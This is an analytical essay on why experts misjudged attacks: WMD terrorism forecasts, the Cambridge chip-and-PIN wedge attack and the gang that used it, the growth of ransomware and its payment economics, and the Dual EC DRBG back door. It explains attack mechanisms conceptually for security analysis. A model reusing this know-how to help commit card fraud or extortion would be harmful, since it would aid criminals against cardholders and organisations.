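Sceptics can point to many alarming forecasts that did not come true. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum was active, no terrorist had carried out a biological attack anywhere near that scale. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), William Rosenau counted Aum as the only group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. A decade later, Bleek knew of only two non-state efforts to make and release anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the anthrax letters.

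This is evidence against the forecasters, but it doesn't show whether few people want such attacks or few can carry them out. Suppose 1,000 violent groups are active over some period. If 1 per cent of them want mass death by disease and 1 per cent of those have the skill, the expected number of attacks is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if 10 per cent want it and only 0.1 per cent of those have the skill. The difference would show only if skill became more common. If one in ten of the willing groups had the skill, the expected number of attacks would be one in the first case and ten in the second.

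Jenkins's better argument of 1977 offers a way to tell them apart by looking at what groups do with weapons they already know how to use. Most still kill far fewer people than they could with those weapons. Jenkins wrote in 2006 that some terrorists operated below their capacity and that even fanatical jihadists argued over which killings were counterproductive. But the September 2001 attacks had shown that at least one capable organisation had no such limit. The CNAS (2011) announcement of Danzig's study compares the risk to Russian roulette, in which many chambers prove harmless but some are loaded.

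Ignoring motive altogether also has drawbacks. Jenkins complained that after 2001 analysts would find a weakness, imagine a terrorist to exploit it and then treat the scenario as first possible, then probable, then inevitable and finally imminent. He also cited the invasion of Iraq as an example of a government acting on suspicion alone, against weapons that turned out not to exist. He remained sceptical about nuclear terrorism, the danger he had started with, and argued that the threat was overblown in a 2016 debate with Lauder in *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat*.

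Jenkins preferred exercises in which analysts plan an operation as terrorists would. The analysts usually find some attacks harder or less attractive than they had seemed, and Jenkins noted that real terrorists keep returning to familiar methods such as vehicle attacks. The approach works best for attackers who judge effort and risk roughly as the analysts do. A sensible team playing Aum would have given up on biological weapons after the failures of 1990, but Aum went back to them twice.

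## Stolen bank cards used without a PIN, 2010 to 2011

Thieves have an obvious motive for card fraud, so a bank that dismisses a new kind has to argue that it would cost too much or that thieves have easier options. British and French banking bodies made both arguments in early 2010, when four computer scientists at the University of Cambridge showed how to pay with a stolen card without knowing its PIN. A gang used this kind of attack about 7,000 times in 2011.

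### A check the bank could not see

Chip and PIN is the British name for the EMV (Europay, MasterCard and Visa) payment standard. In a British shop, the customer types a PIN into a terminal, which passes it to the chip on the card, and the chip reports whether the PIN is correct. In 2010, *Chip and PIN is Broken*, by Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, showed that nothing proved this response came from the card, so a device between the card and the terminal could report any PIN as correct.

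The terminal then recorded that the card had checked the PIN, and the receipt read "Verified by PIN". The card had received no PIN and processed the payment as if the customer were going to sign. The bank assumed that the terminal had not asked for a PIN, so it approved the payment. The card's data could have exposed the contradiction, but the terminal could not read them and the bank did not know what the terminal had recorded. The attack did not work at British cash machines because they sent the PIN to the bank for checking.

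The researchers sent their findings to the industry in early December 2009 and published them on 11 February 2010. They had made payments at real shops using cheap equipment that fitted in a backpack, and cards from most major British banks had proved vulnerable.

### "Why would someone commit fraud in this way?"

The UK Cards Association, the banks' trade body, replied that "this complicated method will never present a real threat". According to MoneySavingExpert's *Chip and PIN fraud danger uncovered* (2010), its spokeswoman said that a thief would need the customer's card, and could then commit fraud much more simply and with much less risk. In Out-Law News' *PIN hack could leave cardholders exposed to losses, say researchers*, a spokeswoman accepted that the attack was feasible but asked, "why would someone commit fraud in this way?" She said the thief could buy goods online without a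 PIN, and would have only a "tiny window" before the owner reported the card missing.

This is the "easier route" form of the no-motive argument. The Association had good grounds for it in the fraud figures that Murdoch presented to an American audience that month, in *Chip & PIN 5 years on* (2010).

| Type of fraud in Britain | Losses in 2008 | Change since 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without presenting the card, such as online | £328.4m | up 118% |
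| Counterfeit cards | £169.8m | up 31% |
| Lost and stolen cards | £54.1m | down 53% |
| Online banking | £52.5m | up 330% |

As chip and PIN spread, criminals had moved to online purchases and to copies of the card's old magnetic stripe, which still worked abroad. The Cambridge paper conceded part of the point. It said the no-PIN attack might become one of the most attractive to criminals if the magnetic stripe disappeared, but added that thieves could already use the attack in countries that required chip payments.

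But showing that most thieves have an easier route only supports the conclusion that the attack would be rare. To conclude that it would never happen, the Association also had to claim that nobody could carry it out, and it said that neither banks nor police had any evidence of criminals with that capability. The French card body, the GIE des Cartes Bancaires, had said in January 2010 that using the method outside a laboratory would require "highly sophisticated material", meaning equipment. On its own, that is a claim about capability and cost, and it is a reason to expect no attacks only if criminals can make as much money with less trouble.

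The security firm Thales also wrote in *Chip and PIN* (2010) that no system is bulletproof and that the aim is to make breaking it "unprofitable for criminals". That aim is sensible, but whether the no-PIN attack was unprofitable depended on how criminals would organise it.

### One engineer, many thieves

The researchers answered that the attack took about as much skill as an undergraduate electronics project. The University of Cambridge's *EMV PIN verification "wedge" vulnerability* pointed out that criminals were already building miniature devices that were harder to make, which hid inside payment terminals and recorded card details and PINs. The researchers also argued that if thieves had so little time to use a stolen card, the banks would have had little reason to introduce PINs.

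Their best point was that one capable criminal could design the equipment and sell it to others who had no idea how it worked. The Association had pictured a thief holding one stolen card, and for that thief the attack would have been a poor use of time. Suppose the device costs £50,000 to design and £100 per copy to make. A thief who uses one copy pays £50,100, but a gang that uses 40 pays £1,350 for each because it pays for the design only once.

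Capability therefore has to include what people can buy, borrow or get from a colleague, as well as expertise that an AI system supplies. The number of criminals able to design such a device is a poor guide to how many could use one.

The industry had misjudged criminals' skill before, according to Ross Anderson, one of the four researchers. In a letter to the Association, *Responsible disclosure and academic freedom* (Anderson, 2011), he recalled that his group had shown in 2008 how to tap widely used payment terminals. A spokesman had replied that criminals were not skilled enough, although criminals were already tampering with terminals in transit through Dubai. Anderson was a party to the dispute and his letter is angry, but Murdoch, in his 2010 talk, had also described criminals tampering with terminals at or near the factory.

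### Forty forged cards

In May 2011 the GIE des Cartes Bancaires noticed that someone in Belgium was using about a dozen cards stolen in France a few months earlier. A court ordered a forensic investigation, which *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) describes. The investigators used X-rays and measurements of a forged card's power consumption to establish that it contained two chips. One came from a stolen card and could prove to the terminal that it was genuine. The other intercepted the PIN check and falsely reported that the PIN was correct. The gang had fitted both into the plastic body of another stolen card. About 40 such forgeries turned up, and the investigators believed this was the most sophisticated smart card fraud yet encountered.

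In slides on *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, Ferradi put the net loss at less than €600,000 over 7,000 transactions. That is an average of 175 purchases per forged card, at less than €90 each, which is hard to explain if the cards worked only for the short time before their owners reported the theft. In *Just how sophisticated will card fraud techniques become?*, on Bentham's Gaze, Murdoch explained that the gang's cards also stopped the terminal from checking with the bank, so they kept working after the theft was reported. His own group had not thought of this method, which would have failed in Britain because terminals there contacted the bank about almost every payment.

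The gang resold the goods it bought, which turned access to other people's accounts into money it could keep. This also helped to expose the thieves, who kept returning to the same few places, as Help Net Security's *Criminals hacked chip-and-PIN system by perfecting researchers' PoC attack* reported. Investigators compared the times and places of the purchases with records of the mobile phone SIM cards nearby, according to SecurityWeek's *Fraudsters Stole $680,000 Via MitM Attack on EMV Cards*. This led them to a 25-year-old woman and then to other members, including the engineer who had made the cards. Police arrested five people in 2011 and 2012.

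The gang divided the work much as the researchers had predicted, with one engineer equipping several thieves, although he worked with a single group and did not sell kits online. Murdoch saw no strong evidence for or against the engineer having learned the method from the Cambridge paper. The gang had 15 months to read the paper and improve on it, but French criminals had been making fraudulent chip cards since at least 2001 and could have found the flaw themselves. Murdoch had heard privately that the paper prompted banks to start looking for signs of the attack, so it may have led them to discover a fraud that was already under way.

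### A real attack and a small one

The French card body wrongly thought that the difficulty of the attack would keep it in the laboratory. Making the forgeries took great skill, and a criminal had that skill. In Britain, the Association had said in a fuller version of its statement that the method would never threaten "our customers' cards". The known forgeries used French cards in Belgium, so they do not strictly refute that claim. But they do refute the reasoning behind it, because the gang could have used its stolen cards for simpler frauds and chose the complicated one.

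The industry was much more accurate about scale. The gang took roughly £520,000 at the exchange rate of the time. Murdoch's *Payment Security* (2014) gives British losses from card, cheque and online banking fraud as £410.6 million in 2011, so the gang's takings were equivalent to about 0.13 per cent of that total. The cards were French, so British losses are only a rough comparison, but French losses would have to be very much smaller to change the conclusion. The takings were equivalent to only about 1 per cent even of the £54.1 million that Britain lost to fraud on lost and stolen cards in 2008.

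Most thieves kept using easier methods. UK Finance, the banks' current trade body, reports that losses to counterfeit cards have fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years, while criminals stole £215 million through remote purchases in the first half of 2025. Less than two weeks after the announcement, Mike Bond, another of the four researchers, gave a talk titled *Chip & PIN is NOT Broken* (2010), in which he asked whether the bankers and the academics could both be right. To a large extent they were, because the attack was practical but, as far as anyone has shown, rare.

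"As far as anyone has shown" is an important limit here, since a fraud total includes only the cases that somebody recognised as fraud.

### Who paid when the record said "PIN"

Before chip and PIN, British banks generally refunded victims, because criminals could copy a magnetic stripe and forge a signature. Murdoch told his American audience that after the change, banks held customers liable if a thief had used the right PIN, on the grounds that they must have been careless with it. If the shop had accepted a signature instead, the shop paid. The industry called this the "liability shift". A 2009 survey by the consumer organisation Which? found that one in five British fraud victims did not get all their money back.

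Murdoch and colleagues described the result as moral hazard, meaning that those who could prevent a loss had less reason to do so because others would bear it. A bank that passes a loss to its customers sees less fraud in its own accounts, so it has less reason to pay for a repair. The Association also had an interest in dismissing the attack, which could matter even if its spokespeople were honest. If it had agreed that thieves could pay without a PIN, every customer in a dispute could have cited the admission against a bank whose main evidence was a record that the PIN had been correct.

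The same arrangement made evidence of the attack hard to find. A victim whose receipt read "Verified by PIN" looked like a careless customer, so the Association could truthfully say that it knew of no such crimes. It claimed that banks could check afterwards whether the thief in a suspect transaction had used the correct PIN. But when the researchers asked for the data on behalf of fraud victims, the banks almost always refused. One customer got his money back only because he obtained the shop's copies of the receipts. They carried a code showing that the shop had accepted a signature, although his bank had insisted that its records showed a PIN.

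The researchers had interests of their own, since finding a dramatic flaw brings publicity, and Bond worked for a company that sold security software to banks. When someone has an interest in a claim, that is a reason to ask for evidence that person does not control, though it does not make the claim false. The researchers' demonstrations at live terminals came closer to such evidence than the banks' private records did.

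In December 2010 the Association's chair, Melanie Johnson, complained to the university about a student's thesis on a hand-held device for intercepting card transactions. *Scholars chip in with a defence of freedom* (Fearn, 2011) quotes her worry that it could help organised crime. Ten months earlier the Association had seen no real threat from the method. According to Anderson's letter, Johnson also claimed that the attack no longer worked. Anderson said at the time that only Barclays had changed its systems (*Cambridge boffins rebuff banking industry take down request*, The Register, 2010), and he later found that the attack worked again on a Barclays card.

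Murdoch and colleagues had warned in 2010 that the proposed fixes might require reissuing cards or rebuilding payment networks, which would have been a better excuse for delay. But once the French forgeries appeared, the forensic team developed and deployed two ways to stop them within a week. Murdoch concluded that the gang could not have committed its fraud if the banks had acted when his group first warned them.

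### The next flaw

The Cambridge group's later research began with the case of Alex Gambin, a customer of HSBC in Malta. A pickpocket took his wallet in Mallorca, and within an hour someone had used his card to make five cash withdrawals totalling €1,350, although he had never written down his PIN. The bank did not refund him.

Each chip payment includes a number that should be impossible to guess, so that nobody can record a card's response in advance and use it later. In the log of Gambin's withdrawals, these numbers looked more like a counter. Bond, Choudary and colleagues showed in *Chip and Skim* (2012) that a criminal who could predict the number and had brief access to a card could in effect clone it.

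The UK Cards Association called this fraud "technically complicated" and said there was "absolutely no evidence" of it in the real world. According to Murdoch's slides, this reply came in September 2014, two years after the group first posted its paper and three years after the forged cards turned up in Belgium. It was more careful than the 2010 reply because it did not say the attack would never happen.

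It may also have been correct. In *Chip and Skim* (2012), a post on their blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers wrote that they had indications that criminals knew of the flaw, and that they believed it explained many unsolved withdrawals. But they found numbers that were not properly random at half of the cash machines they examined, so the flaw in Gambin's machine could have been a coincidence. The bank's log could not settle the question, because a payment made with a recorded response would look like one made with the real card.

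## Ransomware, from a 1996 paper to an industry

The gang that forged bank cards in 2011 made money by buying goods and reselling them. Someone who breaks into a stranger's computer often finds nothing to resell, because most files are valuable only to their owner. Ransomware lets the attacker profit from such files by making them unusable and charging the owner to restore them. In 1996, two researchers explained how to do this reliably, but it did not become a large criminal business until after 2013, mainly because criminals had no safe way to collect the money.

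### The AIDS disk of 1989

In December 1989 someone mailed at least 10,000 floppy disks from London to computer users in Europe, Africa and elsewhere. The addresses came from a computer magazine's subscriber list and an AIDS conference in Stockholm. A program on the disk asked users about their lives and estimated their risk of catching AIDS. It also counted how many times the computer started. After about 90 starts it scrambled the names of the user's files and hid the files. It then demanded $189 or $378 for a software "lease", payable to a post office box in Panama.

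The disk caused alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Data Disk Has PC-Damaging Virus* reported damage at hospitals from London to Stockholm and quoted a flyer that wrongly warned American government researchers that the program had destroyed all the data on affected machines. Jim Bates, who took the program apart for the trade journal Virus Bulletin (January 1990), found that it changed the names of files but left their contents alone. The program itself contained everything needed to reverse the change. Bates wrote one tool to remove the program and another to recover the files, and the removal tool was soon available free in more than 90 countries.

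Purdue cyberTAP's *Viruses of the 80s* attributes the scheme's poor profits to how easily victims could undo the damage, but the payment method was just as weak. Victims had to post money to Panama and wait for a disk to come back. The sender also left records by setting up a company in Panama, renting an address in London and buying mailing labels from the magazine. WGBH's *The strange history of ransomware* (2017) calls the post office box the 20th century's equivalent of Bitcoin, but a box is much slower and the police can watch it.

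About seven weeks after the mailing, the FBI arrested Joseph Popp, an American zoologist, at his parents' home in Ohio. British police wanted him on blackmail charges. Virus Bulletin (March 1990) reported that he denied any financial interest in the company and said, through his lawyer, "I never made a penny out of this".

Some of the first people to examine the disk doubted that it was simple extortion. Solomon, Nielson and Meldrum (1989), who published a technical report within two weeks, found it "hard to believe that many people would send off their money". They thought the mailing had probably cost more than 20,000, presumably in pounds, and asked who would spend so much. The other explanations they considered were sabotage, a plan to send a second ransom note later, and "simple crackpots" with no motive.

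The scheme was less absurd than Solomon and colleagues thought. If it cost £20,000, or roughly $32,000 at the time, about 170 payments of $189 would have covered it, which is fewer than one in 50 of the people who received a disk. Still, they responded sensibly to their uncertainty by writing that the motive was unknown and, for that reason, giving cautious advice on removing the program.

### Damage that only the attacker can undo

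In *Cryptovirology* (1996), Adam Young of Columbia University and Moti Yung of IBM started from a weakness that the AIDS disk shared with other malicious programs of the time. They observed that a victim can always freeze a malicious program and study it. If the program contains the key that unlocks the files, the victim can find it. They argued that, in principle, a victim with unlimited computing power can undo any damage that the attacker can undo.

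Public-key encryption works against real victims because their computing power is limited. Anyone with the public key can lock data, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. The malicious program contains the public key, and the attacker keeps the private one. The victim can't find the private key by studying the program, and calculating it from the public key would take far too long.

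The attacker therefore has something to sell. Young and Yung acknowledged that the method fails if the victim has a backup, because the victim can then restore the files without the attacker's help. They tested the idea with an experimental virus on a Macintosh but did not publish its code.

### What the sceptics said

Young and Yung described the reception of their work in a 2017 article also titled *Cryptovirology*. Some people at their lectures agreed that the threat was real. Others insisted that the attack was pointless because it gained the attacker nothing more than deleting the hard drive would, or said that no victim would ever pay. After they published a book on the subject in 2004, an expert on computer viruses wrote that the book was of "little practical use" to people who seriously study malicious software.

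The first objection was wrong because owners may pay for files that someone can restore, even though they have no reason to pay for files that are gone for good. The claim that no victim would pay was a prediction that had to hold for almost everyone, because an attacker who can reach thousands of computers needs only a few victims to pay.

This is the researchers' own account, written after events had proved them right, and it does not name the people who dismissed the idea. The hostile reviewer was probably Rob Slade, who reviewed *Malicious Cryptography* (2004) on a security mailing list that December. Two months earlier, Times Higher Education's *It takes a cryptovirus to fight one* (2004) had called the book "captivating", so the reception was mixed. Young and Yung read too much into the criticism when they wrote that it amounted to telling the public not to worry about ransomware, since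 a book can describe a real danger and still be of little use to specialists.

The evidence that people dismissed ransomware is therefore weaker than in the bank card case, where the industry's own statements survive. The best record from the time is the 1989 report on the AIDS disk, which expressed doubt that many people would pay. But the report covered only one crude program, whose damage looked easy to reverse.

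### Seventeen years without a way to collect

For about 17 years after the 1996 paper, the sceptics seemed to be right. Researchers had compared several strains of ransomware by 2008, but it remained a minor crime. An extortionist has to give victims a way to pay, which the police can use to trace the extortionist. A bank transfer leads to an account, which the bank can freeze. Collecting small sums from thousands of people increases the risk, because any one of them may go to the police while the payments are still coming in.

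Whether a ransomware attack makes a profit can depend on monetisation, the step that turns access to a system or its data into money the attacker can keep. Suppose an attack reaches 10,000 computers, 2 per cent of the victims are willing to pay $300, and the preparations cost $20,000. The ransoms would total $60,000. If the police close the payment route after a tenth of the money has arrived, the attacker receives $6,000 and loses $14,000, even without counting the risk of prison. If all the money arrives, the attacker makes $40,000 with no more skill and no greater fear among the victims.

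Young and Yung had anticipated the problem of collecting payment. According to their 2017 article, their original paper proposed that the attacker demand electronic money. Bitcoin, which began operating in 2009, made this practical by letting a victim pay a stranger in another country without going through a bank that might block or reverse the payment.

Every bitcoin payment is on a public record, though without names, and investigators use this record to estimate what ransomware gangs earn. But a bitcoin address alone does not tell the police who controls it, and no company can freeze the money while it stays at that address. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) found that ransomware payments were still mostly in bitcoin, although other users had moved towards stablecoins, whose value usually follows the dollar. The companies that issue stablecoins often freeze criminals'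 funds, which may be one reason extortionists prefer bitcoin.

The turning point was CryptoLocker, a ransomware program that appeared in 2013 and accepted bitcoin as well as prepaid vouchers. *A Key-Management-Based Taxonomy for Ransomware*, by Bajpai, Sood and Enbody, places the earlier AIDS program among those that left the means of recovery on the victim's computer. CryptoLocker's operators kept the private key, as Young and Yung had described, so victims could not undo the damage themselves. Bitcoin and vouchers gave the operators a practical way to collect the ransom.

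Other changes would have helped ransomware even without bitcoin. In 1995 most home computers connected to the internet only occasionally, over a telephone line. By 2013 far more people kept their photographs and business records on machines that were always online, so attackers could reach more victims who had more to lose.

Better encryption seems to explain less of the growth. Bajpai and colleagues examined 25 ransomware samples and found poor designs as late as 2018, five years after CryptoLocker. Criminals could make money with mediocre software, but they needed a way to collect payment.

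### From a program to a trade

Once ransoms were easy to collect, criminals began to specialise. Developers now sell or lease ransomware to others who carry out the attacks, which is known as ransomware as a service. Unlike the card gang's engineer, who equipped a few thieves he worked with, these developers may never meet their customers. A developer who charges a subscription can profit even if a particular customer never collects a ransom.

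Other criminals break into companies and sell the access. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites the security firm Darkweb IQ, which put the average price of access to a victim at about $1,400 in 2023 and $439 in 2026. Low costs make it worthwhile to attack smaller companies. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims, reports in *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) that the ransomware group Akira attacks large numbers of mid-sized companies. Akira generally demands less, and its victims pay more often than average.

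Victims also improved their defences, especially their backups, which Young and Yung had recommended. Many could now restore their files without paying, so gangs began to steal data and threaten to publish it. ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026) lists steadily falling payment rates among the main reasons for this change. In the second quarter of 2026, criminals stole data in 76 per cent of the cases described in Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). Many of these attacks involve no encryption. Gangs can therefore do without the technique Young and Yung described, but they still need a way to collect the money.

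A gang's promise to delete stolen data is a weaker offer than a decryption key, because a victim who pays can test a key at once but cannot check that the data have been deleted. Many lawyers and security advisers nevertheless recommended paying LockBit, then a leading ransomware gang. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), they assumed that LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its promises, since future victims would not pay a gang that broke them.

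This was another no-motive argument, and it was partly wrong. When police took down LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. Keeping the data did not hurt LockBit's reputation as long as nobody found out. The discovery does not show that the gang published paying victims' data, so the advisers may have been right that publication was unlikely in the short term.

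Some gangs now read the files they steal so they can make more specific threats. AI can make this work much cheaper, as a later section explains.

### What ransomware earns now

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024. The apparent fall may disappear, because Chainalysis expects the final 2025 figure to reach about $900 million. The Record notes that the first estimate for 2024 was only $813 million and rose as investigators identified more payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the 2025 total was somewhat below those for 2020 and 2021.

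The share of victims who pay depends heavily on who is counted.

| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 48% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | All victims, estimated partly from gangs' own claims | 28% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | 19% |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its own cases involving only stolen data | 15% |

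Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives the highest payment rate, which has stayed near 50 per cent for four years. It excludes victims who stopped the attack before encryption, and they have less reason to pay. The Chainalysis rate may be too low. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), the company says only that the rate was "potentially" a record low, and it warns that some gangs list old victims again or copy names from other gangs. Coveware's clients are not a representative sample either, but the yearly averages in Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* fell from about 77 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2025.

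The people who told Young and Yung that no victim would pay are therefore closer to being right than they were in 2019, but ransomware can still be very profitable. Coveware's clients who paid a ransom in the second quarter of 2026 paid $1.88 million on average. If 19 per cent of victims pay that much, attackers receive an average of about $357,000 per victim, including those who pay nothing. A few very large payments, several of them from law firms, raised the average, and the median payment was only $150,000. But even a much smaller income would cover the price of access many times over.

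### How long the judgement lasts

A judgement that an attack is unprofitable is reliable only while the conditions behind it last. A company that ignored ransomware in 1997 made a reasonable decision and saved money for years. The decision would have become a mistake only if the company had still relied on it in 2013 without checking whether the reasons for it still applied.

Rechecking a decision to dismiss an attack is much easier if the reasons were written down. "No victim would pay" leaves an assessor nothing to watch for except the crime itself, whereas "attackers cannot collect the money without being caught" suggests watching for new ways to pay. An assessor who had written the latter in 1996 would have had reason to look again when bitcoin appeared, four years before CryptoLocker. That would have given many organisations enough time to improve their backups, which also protect against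 fires and broken disks.

Ransomware can also become less profitable. Corsin Camichel, whose company eCrime.ch tracks ransomware gangs' claims, told Chainalysis that attackers seem to be "working harder for diminishing returns". If fewer victims pay each year, some gangs may eventually decide that ransomware isn't worth the effort. But the average price of access to a victim fell by more than two-thirds between 2023 and 2026, so a gang can now profit from victims who would once have been too poor or too unwilling to pay to be worth attacking.

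## A random number generator that made no sense as a back door

Ransomware gangs need to turn access into money, but a spy agency wants the information itself and can spend public money to get it. In 2007 two cryptographers showed that a US government standard for generating random numbers might contain a back door, a hidden way past any encryption that relied on it. Many suspected the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and also intercepts foreign ones. Some experts could not see why the NSA would have wanted such a back door, because the weakness was easy to spot and the generator was so slow that hardly anyone seemed likely to use it. By then, however, a leading security company had been supplying the generator to its customers for three years.

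### Two points on a curve

Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a new secret key, and anyone who can predict that key can read the traffic, however strong the cipher is. Computers can collect only a little true randomness, so they use a program called a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, from which it calculates each output and then its next state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the numbers that follow.

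Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC for short, does these calculations on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a point P to itself *s* times gives a point written *s*P. A computer can do this quickly, but no publicly known method can work back from P and *s*P to *s* in a practical amount of time. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how the generator uses two fixed points, P and Q. If *s* is the current state and x( ) means the first coordinate of a point, then

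output = x(*s*Q)

next state = x(*s*P).

Seeing the output should not help anyone find the next state. But suppose someone knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. Multiplying the output point by *d* gives

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P,

and the first coordinate of *s*P is the next state. The generator discards the first 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

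The trick is easier to see with ordinary numbers. Let Q be 5 and P be 15, so that *d* is 3. If the state is 7, the output is 7 × 5 = 35 and the next state is 7 × 15 = 105, which is *d* times the output. Anyone can find *d* here by dividing 15 by 5. On the curve, finding *d* from P and Q would mean solving the problem that keeps elliptic curve encryption secure. But whoever chose the points could have multiplied P by a secret number to get Q, and then calculated *d* from the secret number.

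Web encryption also exposes some of the generator's output, which gives an eavesdropper a starting point. The two computers begin each connection by exchanging random numbers unencrypted, and the same generator may then produce the numbers used to make their secret key.

### The debate in 2007

NIST published Dual EC in June 2006 as one of four approved generators, although academic cryptographers had already complained that its output was slightly biased. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the larger problem in a short conference talk in August 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They replaced Q with a point of their own, for which they knew *d*, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They did not know how the designers had chosen the real Q, and they stressed on one of their slides that they were not accusing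 NIST of intentionally putting in a back door.

That November, Schneier took the warning to a wider audience in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*. He wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor", said that NIST and the NSA had "some explaining to do", and advised readers not to use the generator "under any circumstances".

But Dual EC also puzzled him. "It makes no sense as a trap door", he wrote, because it was public and rather obvious. It was about a thousand times slower than the other three generators, so he thought no one would use it willingly. Compatibility with older equipment did not explain it either, since replacing one generator with another is easy.

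Schneier thought the generator made no sense as a back door, but he did not dismiss the risk. He based his advice on what someone who knew *d* could do, so a company that followed it was safe from this weakness whatever the NSA intended.

Some people were more willing to give the NSA the benefit of the doubt. One of Schneier's readers could not see how the agency would gain from promoting a slow, broken generator, and thought it more likely that the NSA knew of problems in the other three. A participant in another online discussion, *Is there a backdoor in NIST's SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), thought a back door unlikely. The cryptographer Matthew Green later recalled that "lots of serious people" had said nobody would do such a thing (*Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*). But just over an hour after Schneier posted his essay, another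 of his readers suggested that the government might later require the generator in some circumstances.

NIST kept Dual EC in the standard and told Schneier in a letter that it had "no evidence" that anyone knew the secret numbers behind the back door or ever would. This was a poor reason to keep it, because a spy agency that had the numbers would hide the fact, so NIST would probably have had no evidence either way.

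### How a slow generator found users

Schneier was largely right that few people would choose Dual EC. Microsoft and Cisco included it in products but made other generators the default, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). OpenSSL, a free encryption library used by millions of websites, added it at a sponsor's request. Its project manager, Steve Marquess, wrote in 2013 that he hadn't thought anyone would be "stupid enough to actually use it". He may have been right about OpenSSL's own users, because Bernstein and colleagues report that a bug made the certified version fail its self-test whenever someone selected Dual EC, so probably nobody ever ran it.

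RSA, one of the best-known encryption companies, was the important exception. It had made Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE toolkit in 2004, and other companies built BSAFE into their products. In December 2013, Reuters published *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013), which reported that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that set Dual EC as the default. Menn cited two people familiar with the contract. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year.

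In the longer version of Menn's story in Lincoln Daily News, former employees said that nobody raised the alarm because business leaders, not technologists, had handled the deal. An official said that the NSA then cited early use of Dual EC inside the government in arguing for NIST's approval. That approval gave other companies a reason to include the generator. Companies could in principle choose their own P and Q, but they had to use the published points to get the certification that many government customers required.

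RSA (2013) denied entering a secret contract to adopt a generator it knew was flawed, or ever intending to weaken its products. It said that the NSA had a trusted role in 2004, and that when concerns arose in 2007 it relied on NIST to judge them. It did not specifically deny taking the money. Princeton CITP thought RSA probably had not known of the flaw at the time of the contract, but pointed out that relying on NIST did not explain why Dual EC remained the default after 2007, since NIST had never recommended one of the four generators over the others.

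The dates also leave some doubt about what the payment was for. RSA says it chose Dual EC in 2004, but Menn's revenue figures seem to point to a contract in about 2006. The payment may therefore have kept Dual EC as the default rather than made it the default.

In either case, people who doubted that anyone would choose such a slow generator were considering the wrong person's motive. Programmers who used BSAFE didn't have to prefer Dual EC, because RSA had chosen it for them, and the NSA needed to persuade only one supplier to reach every product that contained the toolkit. A criminal gang could hardly have written a government standard, and would have needed to steal enough to cover the $10 million. An intelligence agency can justify the same expense by what it expects to learn. In a 2020 Reuters report in TechCentral, a former senior NSA official said that agencies continued to seek special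 access to products because they considered it too valuable to give up.

The back door was obvious, but this was less of a drawback than it seemed. Others who read about the flaw still didn't have the number *d*, and nobody outside the NSA could prove that the agency had it. RSA kept Dual EC as its default for six years after the 2007 talk.

### What the evidence shows about intent

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The Times did not name Dual EC but identified it as the 2006 standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers had found a fatal weakness. It wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness and had privately called its promotion of the standard "a challenge in finesse". NIST advised against using Dual EC that month and withdrew it in 2014.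 By December 2013, Schneier's *NSA Spying* treated the NSA's back door as an established fact.

The mathematics is certain, and experiments have shown that the weakness can be exploited in practice. Bernstein and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which they and others put their own points into several encryption libraries and then broke web connections. On a small cluster of computers, the attack took less than three seconds against one version of BSAFE and up to about three hours against Microsoft's library.

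No one has published the *d* that belongs to the NSA's own points, so the claim that the agency kept it is a strong inference rather than an established fact. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for "some random private key". He added that the NSA had rejected generating Q in a way that would have made *d* much harder to know, and that he was not allowed to discuss that idea publicly. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had worked out the back door by January 2005 and applied for a patent that covered using it and preventing it. According to Kelsey, the NSA said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification.

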